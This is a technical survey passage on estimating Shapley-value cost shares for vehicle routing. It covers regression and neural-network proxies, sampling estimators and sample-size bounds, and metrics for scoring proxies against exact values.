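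Aziz and colleagues tested the blend by fitting it to nine tenths of the data and scoring it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The average R-squared was 0.8825, which means the blend's squared errors were about 12 per cent as large as those from giving every stop in the data the same average share. Its typical error was therefore about a third of the spread in the Shapley shares.

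Part of that spread comes from differences in route length. The average share is 1/4 with four stops and 1/20 with twenty, so splitting every bill equally would already give a positive R-squared. Judging from the errors that Aziz and colleagues report, an equal split would reach roughly 0.4, and the blend's R-squared among routes of the same length would be closer to 0.8.

The blended shares do not generally add up to 1. The depot shares and the moat shares each add up to 1, so the blended shares on a route of $n$ stops add up to $0.897 + 0.009n$, which equals 1 at between 11 and 12 stops. This is because a least-squares fit reproduces the average share in its training data, which here is 1/12, so the shares from the unrounded formula add up to 1 at twelve stops.

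Aziz and colleagues give no rescaling step. If the company divides by the sum, the blend becomes a weighted average of depot distance, moat packing and an equal split:

| Stops | Sum before rescaling | Weight on depot distance | Weight on moat packing | Weight on equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.933 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.077 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
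| 40 | 1.257 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The weight on the equal split grows because the proxy uses the same constant, 0.009, for all route lengths. Replacing it with $0.103/n$ would make the shares add up to 1 on every route and keep the weights fixed.

The blend also inherits the ambiguity of moat packing. In the square with three stops, the far stop's rescaled share is 0.336 or 0.431, depending on which optimal packing the solver returns. The Shapley share is 0.402, and depot distance alone gives 0.414. (Three stops are fewer than on any route in the training data.)

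### Features and models

Gückel and Fontaine used many more features and more flexible models. They generated 5,000 maps for each size from 7 to 15 nodes, placing a depot and customers at random in a square with sides of 100. The depot counts as a node, so the largest maps have 14 customers. They computed the exact Shapley values, trained the models on 80 per cent of the maps and tested them on the rest. They did the same for problems with several trucks of limited capacity, using maps of 7 to 13 nodes.

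Exact values took a lot of computation because a general-purpose solver ran separately for each coalition, and fourteen customers form 16,383 coalitions. For single tours, Bellman's dynamic programme would have found every coalition's cost in one run, and could probably have supplied exact training values for somewhat larger maps.

The features fall into four groups, with a fifth for the capacity problem:

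| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Distance | To the depot, to each of the five nearest customers, to the centre of all customers, and on average to the others |
| Whole map | Number of customers, total cost, coordinates of the customer and the depot, and statistics of all the coordinates |
| Cost | Marginal cost to the full group, and the saving from skipping the customer on the existing tour |
| Clusters | Number of clusters, size and area of the customer's own cluster, and distances to cluster centres |
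| Capacity (several trucks only) | The customer's demand, its cluster's demand, and truck capacity relative to total demand |

Many features are relative, meaning the customer's figure is divided by the average on the same map. Relative depot distance is therefore $n$ times the share under the depot distance rule, and relative marginal cost is $n$ times the share under the re-routed margin. The models can combine these rules of thumb differently depending on the customer's surroundings.

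Gückel and Fontaine compared six types of model. The last two columns give the mean percentage error on the test maps after rescaling.

| Model | How it predicts | One truck | Several trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions | 2.40% | 3.51% |
| Polynomial regression | Adds up weighted features, their powers and their products | 3.61% | 4.33% |
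| Support vector regression | Fits a function while ignoring errors below a set margin | 4.10% | 4.79% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones | 4.22% | 4.87% |
| Random forest | Averages many separate decision trees | 6.75% | 6.73% |
| Nearest neighbours | Averages the Shapley values of the most similar customers in the training data | 19.15% | 18.17% |

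The network was also more accurate than SHAPO, which had an error of 3.40 per cent on the same single-truck maps. Rescaling reduced the network's average error on tours by only 0.16 percentage points, because its raw predictions already added up to nearly the right total.

One of their examples has six customers and a tour of length 280.40:

| Customer | Depot distance | Re-routed margin | Neural network | Shapley value |
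|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.42 | 10.60 | 8.77 | 8.72 |
| 2 | 72.28 | 133.17 | 99.94 | 99.41 |
| 3 | 54.24 | 11.47 | 39.68 | 39.25 |
| 4 | 54.15 | 0.19 | 38.62 | 38.48 |
| 5 | 51.23 | 111.74 | 70.59 | 71.36 |
| 6 | 34.09 | 13.25 | 22.81 | 23.18 |

Customers 3 and 4 are close together, so the depot-distance rule charges them too much and the re-routed-margin rule charges them too little. Both rules charge customer 1 too much, so no weighted average of the two could equal that customer's Shapley value. The network's charge is within 1.1 per cent of the Shapley value for all three customers.

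Once trained, the network takes about 0.00003 seconds per customer. Calculating the features takes longer, mainly because each marginal cost requires computing another tour. On a 15-node map, this took 16.5 seconds with exact tours and 0.11 seconds with a fast approximate method. The approximate marginal costs raised the mean error by 0.37 percentage points.

### Training on imperfect values

Exact training values are unavailable for long routes, so Gückel and Fontaine tested how much accuracy the network loses when it learns from approximate ones. In one experiment, they replaced each exact Shapley value with an average over only 50 random joining orders. These averages were off by 13.3 per cent on average for single tours, but training on them raised the network's error by only 1.75 percentage points, to 4.15 per cent.

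They also calculated labels from approximate tours. Their method builds a tour by always sending the truck to the nearest unvisited customer, then repeatedly removes a few random customers and reinserts each where it adds the least distance. A weak version made tours 2.28 per cent too long on average, and a stronger one, with more rounds and more removals, made them 0.46 per cent too long. The table shows the network's resulting errors against exact Shapley values. "Largest" is the largest percentage error on each map, averaged over the maps.

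| Labels | One truck, mean | One truck, largest | Several trucks, mean | Several trucks, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.40% | 7.51% | 3.51% | 10.17% |
| 50 sampled orders, exact routes | 4.15% | 12.34% | 4.60% | 12.90% |
| All coalitions, weak method | 3.83% | 14.29% | 6.30% | 25.19% |
| All coalitions, stronger method | 2.98% | 10.17% | 4.27% | 14.33% |
| 250 sampled orders, weak method | 4.27% | 15.71% | 6.83% | 26.22% |
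| 250 sampled orders, stronger method | 3.22% | 10.74% | 4.56% | 15.14% |

For one truck, the weak method gives a lower mean error than 50 sampled orders, but its largest error is higher. With several trucks, it more than doubles the largest error.

Random errors do less harm because they cancel during fitting. Write a label as $y = SV + e$, where $e$ is its error, and let $f$ be the model's prediction. The average squared error in training is

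$$E[(y-f)^2] = E[(SV-f)^2] + E[e^2] + 2E[(SV-f)\,e].$$

If the errors average zero on every map, as they do with randomly sampled joining orders, the last term is zero. The middle term does not depend on the model. Given enough maps, the model that best fits the noisy labels therefore also best fits the true values. With a limited number of maps, some noise remains. For example, a prediction that in effect averages 100 independent labels, each wrong by about 13 per cent, will still be wrong by about 1.3 per cent. Training for too long also makes a network reproduce the errors of individual labels, and Gückel and Fontaine found that stopping earlier helped when the labels were imperfect.

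Systematic errors do not cancel, however many maps there are. If the labels for a certain kind of customer are too high by an average of $b$, the best-fitting prediction for such customers is also too high by $b$. Approximate tours cause this kind of error because they tend to get worse as routes get longer. The weak method's tours were 1.20 per cent too long with nine nodes and 4.42 per cent too long with fifteen, a rise of about half a percentage point per node. On a tour of length 300, this adds 1.5 to the apparent marginal cost of whichever customer joins. The error is 2.5 per cent for a customer who really adds 60, but 30 per cent for one who adds 5. Gückel and Fontaine traced the large errors mainly to customers with very small Shapley values, whose marginal costs the approximate method overstates.

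The same distinction applies to a newer possible source of labels. Gückel (2026), in *Fair and efficient urban freight management*, computes exact Shapley values within every group of $\beta$ customers, averages them for each customer with weights based on the groups' routing costs, and scales the results to the total. With $\beta = 1$, this divides the total in proportion to stand-alone cost, and with $\beta = n$ it gives the exact Shapley values. For twenty customers and $\beta = 4$, it needs about 6,200 coalition costs instead of about a million, all for tours of at most four customers. Gückel suggests using the results to train the network. However, the method leaves out what a customer adds to a large group, so its errors are probably systematic and the network would learn them.

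### From small maps to long routes

Another way to avoid labels that take a lot of computation is to train on small maps and apply the model to larger ones. Gückel and Fontaine trained the network on single tours with at most 12 nodes. Its mean error was higher than with training on all sizes, by 0.37 percentage points on maps with 13 nodes, 0.66 with 14 and 1.02 with 15 (4.47 against 3.45 per cent). For several trucks, training on at most 10 nodes raised the mean error at 13 nodes from 3.98 to 5.38 per cent.

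These losses are small, but so was the gap in size. The loss on tours grew by about a third of a percentage point per node. At that rate it would reach nearly 8 points at 35 nodes, though the growth may not stay linear.

Gückel and Fontaine therefore trained a network on maps with 31 to 35 nodes, using labels from sampled orders and the stronger approximate method. Labelling a 35-node map took about 85 seconds, so 1,500 such maps would take about 36 hours. The predictions for maps of this size correlated with the labels at 0.94 for one truck and 0.97 for several. These correlations show that the network can learn such labels on longer routes, but they don't measure how close the labels or the predictions are to the Shapley value. If the approximate tours systematically favour some customers, the predictions can share that error and still correlate well with the labels.

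### Fairness and checking a charge

Rescaling guarantees efficiency, but the fitting does not guarantee the Shapley value's other properties. Gückel and Fontaine acknowledge this, but argue that the predictions are close enough to nearly preserve those properties. Their argument holds better on average than for individual customers. On single tours with 15 nodes, the prediction was off by more than 9.9 per cent for one customer in twenty.

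The choice of features can break symmetry. The two near stops in the square are interchangeable, but the network uses their coordinates, which differ, so it may charge them different amounts. Turning the map by 90 degrees may change both charges. Adding rotated and mirrored copies of each map to the training data would reduce this problem. The blend does not use coordinates, but it violates the dummy property. A customer located at the depot adds nothing to any tour, yet on a route of twenty stops that customer is charged 0.8 per cent of the bill after rescaling because of the constant term. Both proxies also require the company to remove parking fees first and add them back afterwards.

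A model can instead learn the cost function and leave the Shapley calculation in place. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this to divide responsibility for carbon emissions among power plants and electricity users. A network predicts the emissions of any coalition, which normally requires solving an optimisation problem. A sampling method then estimates the Shapley value from these predictions, with the shares constrained to add up to the true total. On systems with 26 to 1,951 participants, the method finished within the five minutes available in real-time operation. Each training example requires solving one coalition, whereas each exact label in Gückel and Fontaine's method requires solving all of them. The result is approximately the Shapley value of the predicted costs, so two participants who add the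 same predicted cost to every coalition get nearly the same share. But, as with approximate tours, more sampling cannot remove the errors in the predicted costs.

Customers would find it hard to check a charge from Gückel and Fontaine's network. Its first two hidden layers have 208 and 504 units, so the connections between them alone have 104,832 fitted weights, compared with three fitted numbers in the blend. A customer would need the network's weights and the locations of everyone else on the route. The company could also change a charge by retraining the network, even if the route stayed the same.

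Using fewer features makes a charge easier to explain. Gückel and Fontaine measured how much each feature influences the network's predictions, using a method based on the Shapley value. Distance to the depot had the most influence, followed for single tours by the number of customers. A network trained on only the ten most important features had a mean error of 3.5 per cent for one truck and 5.3 per cent for several, but its weights are no easier to interpret. Arroyo (2024), in *Cost Allocation in Vehicle Routing Problems with Time Windows*, instead fitted a linear model to Shapley values estimated by sampling. With a linear formula, a customer who knows the features can recalculate the charge by hand and see how much each feature contributes.

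## Obtaining a reference value by exact calculation and sampling

The reference value for scoring a proxy can be exact on short routes. Aziz and colleagues calculated exact values for up to about 10 stops by enumeration and about 18 with the dynamic programme. For longer routes they sampled joining orders. They also used sampled values as the reference when they scored proxies on routes of 4 to 20 stops, so their results depend on how accurate the sampling was.

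### Permutation sampling

Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley introduced permutation sampling in 1960, in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*, to estimate the voting power of American states in the Electoral College. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, then calculated the same 51-participant game exactly and confirmed their earlier conclusion that the system favours the larger states. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed the method for cooperative games in general. It has three steps:

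1. Draw a joining order at random, with all $n!$ orders equally likely.
2. Add the participants to an empty coalition one at a time in that order. After each addition, calculate the coalition's cost and credit the increase to the participant who has just joined.
3. Repeat this for $m$ orders and divide each participant's total by $m$.

The Shapley value is the average marginal cost over all orders, which is the expected marginal cost in one random order. The estimate is therefore unbiased, with no tendency to be too high or too low, however few orders are sampled. The estimated charges always add up to $c(N)$ because the marginal costs in each order do.

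If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of participant $i$'s marginal cost across orders, the standard error of the estimate from $m$ sampled orders is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Each order gives a new marginal cost for every participant, and as Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues note in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), reusing an order across participants does not weaken the error bound for any of them.

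### Storing solved tours

Random orders often start with the same stops, differently arranged. Aziz and colleagues stored the length of every tour they solved, so that their program never solved the same one twice. The saving is easy to calculate. A particular coalition of $k$ stops fills the first $k$ places in one order out of $\binom{n}{k}$, so the expected number of different coalitions after $m$ orders is

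$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)^{m}\right).$$

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) suggests choosing the number of orders from an expected count of this kind. For the 300,000 orders that Aziz and colleagues used, the formula gives:

| Stops | Possible coalitions | Different tours solved | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
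| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 100% |
| 17 | 131,071 | 131,071 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 929,000 | 89% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 5.8 million | 0.5% |

Once a program has stored the length of every tour, it can put the lengths into the weighted sum over coalitions and get the exact Shapley value. Drawing more orders after that only adds up random selections of numbers it already has. With 20 stops, solving another 13 per cent of tours would have made the reference exact. The sampling program used by Aziz and colleagues solved every tour on routes of 17 stops, so the limit of about 10 stops for enumeration seems to come from how they programmed it. Sampling saves a lot of work only on longer routes. With 30 stops, it requires a few million tours instead of a billion.

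### Sampling subsets instead of orders

There are far fewer coalitions than orders, which is a reason to sample coalitions directly. Aziz and colleagues tested a version that tosses a fair coin for each of the other stops to decide whether it is in the coalition $S$. The program then calculates the cost stop $i$ adds to $S$ and weights it by $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$. Because each stop's charge comes from separate draws, the charges do not add up to $c(N)$, so the program rescales them at the end.

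Permutation sampling and subset sampling were compared on 1,070 maps with 10 stops, for which the exact values were known. Permutation sampling reached a root mean squared error below 0.01 after 1,000 orders, and its error varied much less from map to map than that of subset sampling. It was still more accurate after 100,000 orders. Subset sampling filled the store of solved tours sooner, but this didn't make it more accurate.

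Coin tosses make every coalition equally likely, as in the Banzhaf value, so they rarely produce the very small and very large coalitions that the Shapley value weights most heavily. With 10 stops, the correct multiplier for a marginal cost is about 0.4 when four or five other stops are present and 51 when none are. With 20 stops, the multiplier for the empty coalition is about 26,000, and the program would more often than not fail to draw that coalition in 300,000 draws for a stop, so it would miss the stop's stand-alone cost.

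The test is therefore evidence against using coin tosses, not against sampling coalitions in general. Drawing a size uniformly from 0 to $n-1$ and then a random coalition of that size would give every coalition its proper weight. The test also provides little evidence about computing time, because by the formula above, 1,000 orders on 10 stops require about 1,015 of the 1,023 tours. An exact calculation would have needed only about eight more.

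### How many orders are enough?

Aziz and colleagues wanted each stop's estimate to be within $\varepsilon = 0.75$ km of its Shapley value with a probability of 99.5 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the number of orders must be at least

$$m \geq \frac{Z^2 \sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $Z = 2.81$ for this level of confidence. They did not know the variance $\sigma^2$, so they used the largest value it could have. Their maps were squares with sides of 100 km, whose diagonal is just under 142 km, so a stop adds between 0 and 284 km. A quantity confined to that range varies most if it takes each extreme half the time, which gives $\sigma = 142$. The formula then becomes

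$$m \geq \frac{2.81^2 \times 142^2}{0.75^2} \approx 283{,}000,$$

and they rounded this up to 300,000.

The 99.5 per cent confidence level applies to each stop separately. On a route of 20 stops, the chance that at least one estimate misses the tolerance could be as high as 20 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. Allowing each stop a failure rate of 0.025 per cent keeps that chance to at most 0.5 per cent, but raises $Z$ to about 3.66.

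Maleki and colleagues raise a different objection. The normal distribution is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and without knowing how the marginal costs are distributed, nobody can say how large the error is for a finite number. They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution confined to a range of width $r$. It requires

$$m \geq \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

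orders, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Replacing $2/\delta$ with $2n/\delta$, as in a bound from *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), covers all the participants at once. For 20 stops and the same tolerance, the requirements are:

| Calculation | One stop | All twenty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 283,000 | 481,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 430,000 | 644,000 |

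By these stricter standards 300,000 orders are too few, but all four figures assume a range that is much too wide. Under the triangle inequality, a stop never adds more than the length of a separate round trip to it, because the truck could always make that trip. For a stop 52 km from the depot, the average distance between two random points in the square, the range is 104 km and the standard deviation is at most 52 km, so the first formula requires only 38,000 orders. With 300,000, the standard error for such a stop is below 0.1 km. Estimating the variance from the first few thousand orders would usually lower the requirement further.

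Aziz and colleagues were also overcautious in allowing for the sum of the 20 estimates to exceed the route's length by 15 km. With permutation sampling, the estimates always sum to the exact length.

### How many maps are enough?

A second calculation gave the number of maps. Aziz and colleagues wanted the average error of each proxy to be accurate to within 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence. An error in cost shares lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the number of maps is

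$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}067,$$

which they rounded up to 1,070 for each route length.

A sample of 1070 maps is enough to separate the better proxies, even though their scores differ by less than the 0.03 margin. On maps with 20 stops, the largest error in any stop's cost share averaged 0.0523 for depot distance and 0.0417 for the blend of depot distance and moat packing. This gap is about a third of the margin, but the margin assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, far above the reported standard deviations across maps of 0.0193 and 0.0145. Dividing the reported values by $\sqrt{1070}$ gives standard errors of about 0.0006 and 0.0004, so the gap is roughly 14 times its own standard error, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of maps.

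They came from the same maps, which makes the comparison sharper still. Some maps are hard for every proxy, and this shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts one proxy's error from the other's map by map. If the errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2.$$

Pairing matters more for the 48 real delivery routes with 20 stops, where the two proxies ranked in the opposite order. Depot distance averaged 0.0390 and the blend 0.0412, with standard deviations of 0.0118 and 0.0134. Without pairing, the gap of 0.0022 is smaller than its standard error of 0.0026 and could easily be chance. If the correlation were 0.9, which is plausible because the blend consists largely of depot distance, the standard error would fall to 0.0008 and the gap would be hard to dismiss as chance. Aziz and colleagues do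 not report the correlation, so it is unclear from their averages which proxy is better on those routes.

More random maps would narrow these margins further, but would not show how the proxies score on other kinds of map.

### Noise in the reference

A sampled reference makes a proxy look less accurate than it is, because the variance of the sampling noise adds to the proxy's expected squared error. The same amount is added for every proxy, so the smallest errors are inflated most in proportion. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, a true root-mean-square error of 0.020 appears as 0.0201, but one of 0.001 appears as 0.0022, more than twice its size.

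In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the noise was negligible. A standard error of 0.1 km on a route of about 390 km is 0.0003 of the bill, and even their best proxy had an average largest error about a hundred times that. The 50-order averages that Gückel and Fontaine used only as training labels would make a very poor reference, because even a proxy that returned the exact Shapley value would appear to have an error of 13.3 per cent.

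When exact Shapley values cannot be computed, a researcher can correct for sampling noise in the reference by sampling two independent references. Let $p$ be a stop's share under the proxy, $s$ its Shapley share, and $s+u_1$ and $s+u_2$ the two references, whose errors average zero. The product of the two measured gaps, $(p-s-u_1)(p-s-u_2)$, has an expected value of $(p-s)^2$, the proxy's squared error, because the terms containing $u_1$ or $u_2$ average zero.

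This correction fails if the reference relies on approximate tours. *Shapley Context Pruning* shows that if every coalition's cost is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the resulting Shapley values can be off by $2\epsilon$. Such an error can also make a proxy look more accurate than it is if the proxy uses the same approximate tours as the reference.

### Getting more from each tour

Stratified sampling reduces the noise by fixing how often a stop joins in each place. For every coalition size $k$, the program draws $m_k$ random coalitions of that size and averages what the stop adds to them. It then averages over the sizes:

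$$\widehat{SV}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{b=1}^{m_k}\big(c(S_{k,b} \cup \{i\}) - c(S_{k,b})\big).$$

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) gives the estimator in this form. It is unbiased because each inner average estimates the cost that the stop adds at one place in the order. In the square with three stops, the cost that the far stop adds depends only on its place, so one draw per place gives its exact Shapley value. A single random order gives the added cost for only one place.

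A stop's first and last places in the order each involve only one coalition, so each needs only one calculation. For the other places, *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes the usual refinements, which are to take more draws where marginal costs vary most and to estimate that variation during sampling if it isn't known beforehand. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues report gains of around 30 per cent on average in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. However, each stop needs its own draws, and the charges no longer automatically add up to the total cost.

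A simpler improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse, so that every other stop joins before stop $i$ in exactly one of the two. If savings arise only between pairs of stops, averaging the two orders gives stop $i$ half of each saving it shares, which is its exact Shapley value, as *Shapley Values* (2025) proves. The square also has a small three-way correction, so the result there is only approximate. For the same number of marginal costs, the standard error for the far stop is $0.65a$ from two independent orders and $0.14a$ from an order and its reverse.

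*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) picks each new order to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

### Regression and the newest estimators

Most recent work on estimators comes from machine learning, where the participants are usually the inputs to a model and the "cost" of a coalition is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. The leading methods fit a simple cost function to a sample of coalitions and calculate the Shapley value of the fitted function. They build on a theorem from 1988, which says that the Shapley values are the numbers $x_i$ that minimise

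$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(c(S) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big)^2$$

among all those that add up to $c(N)$. Every coalition in the sample therefore helps to estimate every participant's charge. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, draw a size uniformly and then a coalition of that size. They prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $n \log n$ is enough for a nearly optimal fit, and the charges always add up exactly.

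A sum of separate charges describes most cost functions only crudely, so later methods fit richer functions. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for groups of participants. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines a fitted model with sampling that corrects the model's errors. Because the Shapley value is additive, the sampling only has to estimate the Shapley value of the remainder, $c - \hat{c}$, where $\hat{c}$ is the fitted function. A delivery company could use SHAPO's fixed-order cost as $\hat{c}$, so that the proxy speeds up the estimator instead of replacing it. The remainder should be small and therefore need few samples.

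*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, an estimator that fits only the odd part of the cost function. Any cost function is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac{1}{2}(c(S) - c(N \setminus S))$, and an even part that is the same for a coalition and its complement. In the even part, the amount a participant adds by joining $S$ is the negative of the amount it adds by joining the other participants outside $S$. The Shapley value weights these two amounts equally, so they cancel and the even part contributes nothing to it.

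OddSHAP was tested on eight games with 14 to 101 participants, using about 100 evaluations per participant. It had the best average rank of eleven methods, 1.5 compared with 5.6 for permutation sampling. Its typical error, calculated as the square root of the reported squared error, was between three and nine times smaller than that of permutation sampling in seven of the games and about a hundred times smaller in the eighth. To match OddSHAP's accuracy in those seven games, permutation sampling would need roughly 9 to 80 times as many orders.

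Other estimators use the results so far to choose which coalition to evaluate next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this for costs that take a long time to evaluate, but choosing the coalitions can itself take hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes this selection 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. On games with 13 to 111 participants, *ShapleyOG* was the most accurate for a given total time once a single evaluation took a tenth of a second. OddSHAP was quicker when an evaluation took a hundredth of a second.

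### When an estimator makes a proxy unnecessary

A company that can wait an hour or two needs neither an estimator nor a proxy for routes of up to about 20 stops, because it can solve and store every tour. The timings reported by Aziz and colleagues imply about 5 milliseconds per tour for 20 stops and at least 15 milliseconds for 30. An estimator like OddSHAP, using 100 tours per stop, would need about 10 seconds of routing for 20 stops and perhaps a minute for 30.

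Its accuracy on such routes is uncertain. The error from 50 random orders on Gückel and Fontaine's small maps suggests that 100 orders should give an average error of about 9.4 per cent. If OddSHAP kept its usual advantage, its error would be between 1 and 3 per cent, similar to the 2.4 per cent of their neural network and the 3.4 per cent of SHAPO. However, none of the games in the OddSHAP and ShapleyOG tests is a routing problem, and accuracy depends heavily on the structure of the cost function. One competitor in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests assumes that participants interact only in groups of four or fewer. It beat OddSHAP on most of the models built from decision trees, but did far worse on neural networks, where larger groups do interact.

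With an estimator, a company can also keep sampling until the charges stabilise. That is probably worth a minute of computing for a monthly bill or a contract negotiation, so the case for a proxy there is weak. With several trucks of limited capacity, each coalition can take much longer to solve. This favours an adaptive method such as ShapleyOG, but even that may be too slow for daily use. Planners who compare many ways of assigning stops to trucks still need a proxy, because even 10 seconds per route is too slow for them.

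## Measuring how close a proxy comes: size of error, ranking and fairness properties

Even with a reference value, a company has to choose how to score a proxy against it, and that choice can decide which proxy wins. Suppose five customers share a route that costs \$1,000, and two invented proxies, P and Q, divide the bill like this:

| Customer | Shapley value | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
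| A | \$300 | \$270 | \$400 |
| B | \$260 | \$280 | \$270 |
| C | \$220 | \$190 | \$180 |
| D | \$180 | \$200 | \$120 |
| E | \$40 | \$60 | \$30 |

P is never off by more than \$30, but it ranks B above A and D above C. Q ranks all five customers correctly but charges A \$100 too much.

### Measures of error

Write $s_i$ for customer $i$'s Shapley share of the total and $p_i$ for its share under the proxy. The usual measures for one route are:

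- root mean squared error: $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - s_i)^2}$
- maximum absolute error: $\max_i |p_i - s_i|$
- mean percentage error: $\frac{100}{n}\sum_i |p_i - s_i|/s_i$
- worst percentage error: $100 \max_i |p_i - s_i|/s_i$

Researchers then average each measure over many routes. The two proxies score as follows, including the ranking measures explained below:

| Measure | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
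|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Maximum absolute error | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Mean percentage error | 18% | 23% |
| Worst percentage error | 50% | 33% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 1 |
| Costliest customer ranked first | no | yes |
| Costliest customer in the top three | yes | yes |

The root mean squared error suits a company that uses the proxy to bill every customer and wants one score for all the bills together. Because it squares the errors, one error of \$100 counts as much as a hundred errors of \$10. The mean absolute error doesn't square them and is easier to explain to an accountant. Half the sum of the absolute errors is the total charged to the wrong customers. This amount is \$60 under P and \$110 under Q.

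The maximum absolute error matters when a company negotiates contracts one at a time and wants to know how far off a single charge could be, whether too high or too low. The percentage measures are closer to how a customer would see an error. P overcharges E by only \$20, but that is half of what E should pay, so P's worst percentage error is higher than Q's, even though its largest dollar error is much smaller.

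Aziz and colleagues use "MAPE" for the maximum absolute error as a fraction of the route's cost, while Gückel and Fontaine use it for mean absolute percentage error, its usual meaning. A MAPE of 0.04 in the first paper is therefore a different quantity from a MAPE of 4 per cent in the second. Gückel and Fontaine call the average of the worst percentage errors "MMAXPE".

Squared errors can also exaggerate the gap between two proxies. Levinger and colleagues report that SHAPO, the proxy that keeps the full tour's order, was between 5.5 and 42.3 times better than depot distance. The higher figure is a ratio of mean squared errors, which are in squared dollars, for six passengers. Taking square roots to compare the errors in dollars reduces the ratio to 6.5.

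The average error also depends on whether one takes the square root before or after averaging over rides. Levinger and colleagues take it before, which gives an average error of \$0.24 for SHAPO and \$1.59 for depot distance. Taking the root of their average squared errors gives \$0.33 and \$1.76. SHAPO's error rises proportionally much more, so its errors must be more concentrated in a few bad rides.

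### Why percentage errors explode

A percentage error divides by the Shapley value, so it can be very large for a customer who should pay very little, and it is undefined for one who should pay nothing. In the taxi simulations, the largest errors of the re-routed margin and the shortcut distance were nearly equal, averaging \$4.83 and \$4.84, but their average percentage errors were 86 and 48 per cent. The re-routed margin's percentage error also jumped from 80 per cent with five passengers to 120 with six, then fell to 81 with seven. Its mean absolute error barely changed between five and six passengers (\$2.45 and \$2.43), so the jump probably comes from a few passengers with very small fares.

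The six-customer route that Gückel and Fontaine work through shows the same effect on a small scale. These are the charges under three methods that the earlier table of this route left out:

| Customer | Shapley value | SHAPO | Alternative cost avoided | Sampling, 150 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.72 | 7.73 | 12.93 | 8.99 |
| 2 | 99.41 | 98.51 | 95.96 | 99.09 |
| 3 | 39.25 | 38.31 | 37.61 | 51.54 |
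| 4 | 38.48 | 38.59 | 33.16 | 27.74 |
| 5 | 71.36 | 72.98 | 74.76 | 69.26 |
| 6 | 23.18 | 24.28 | 25.98 | 23.78 |
| Largest error | | 1.62 | 5.32 | 12.29 |
| Mean percentage error | | 3.7% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |

The alternative cost avoided method's largest error is smaller than sampling's, but its mean percentage error is higher. More than half of that mean comes from customer 1, whom the method overcharges by 4.21, or 48 per cent. Its error for customer 4 is larger in distance, at 5.32, but is only 14 per cent.

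Percentage errors are also lopsided, because a proxy that never charges less than zero can undercharge a customer by at most 100 per cent but overcharge by any amount. The mean percentage error therefore tends to favour proxies that undercharge small customers. One remedy is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the total cost, which weights each customer's percentage by the size of its bill. On the six-customer route, this gives 2.0 per cent for SHAPO and 7.4 per cent for the alternative cost avoided method.

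Another option is to report a percentile alongside the mean, as Gückel and Fontaine do. However, the percentile is calculated over customers, not routes. If one customer in twenty has an error above the reported figure, and errors are independent, about half of all routes with fourteen customers would contain such a customer.

### Measures of ranking

Companies often want to know which customers are the most expensive to serve, and for that purpose the exact charges matter less than their order. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If $M$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $N$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties,

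$$\tau = \frac{M-N}{M+N}.$$

Five customers form ten pairs. P puts eight of them in the right order and two in the wrong order, so its tau is 0.6. In general, the proportion of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, and random rankings have an average tau of zero.

Tau gives every inverted pair the same weight, however close the two customers' Shapley values are. On the six-customer route, SHAPO has by far the smallest errors of the three methods but the lowest tau, because it swaps customers 3 and 4. Their Shapley values differ by 2 per cent, which is too little for any sensible company to treat the two differently because of their rank.

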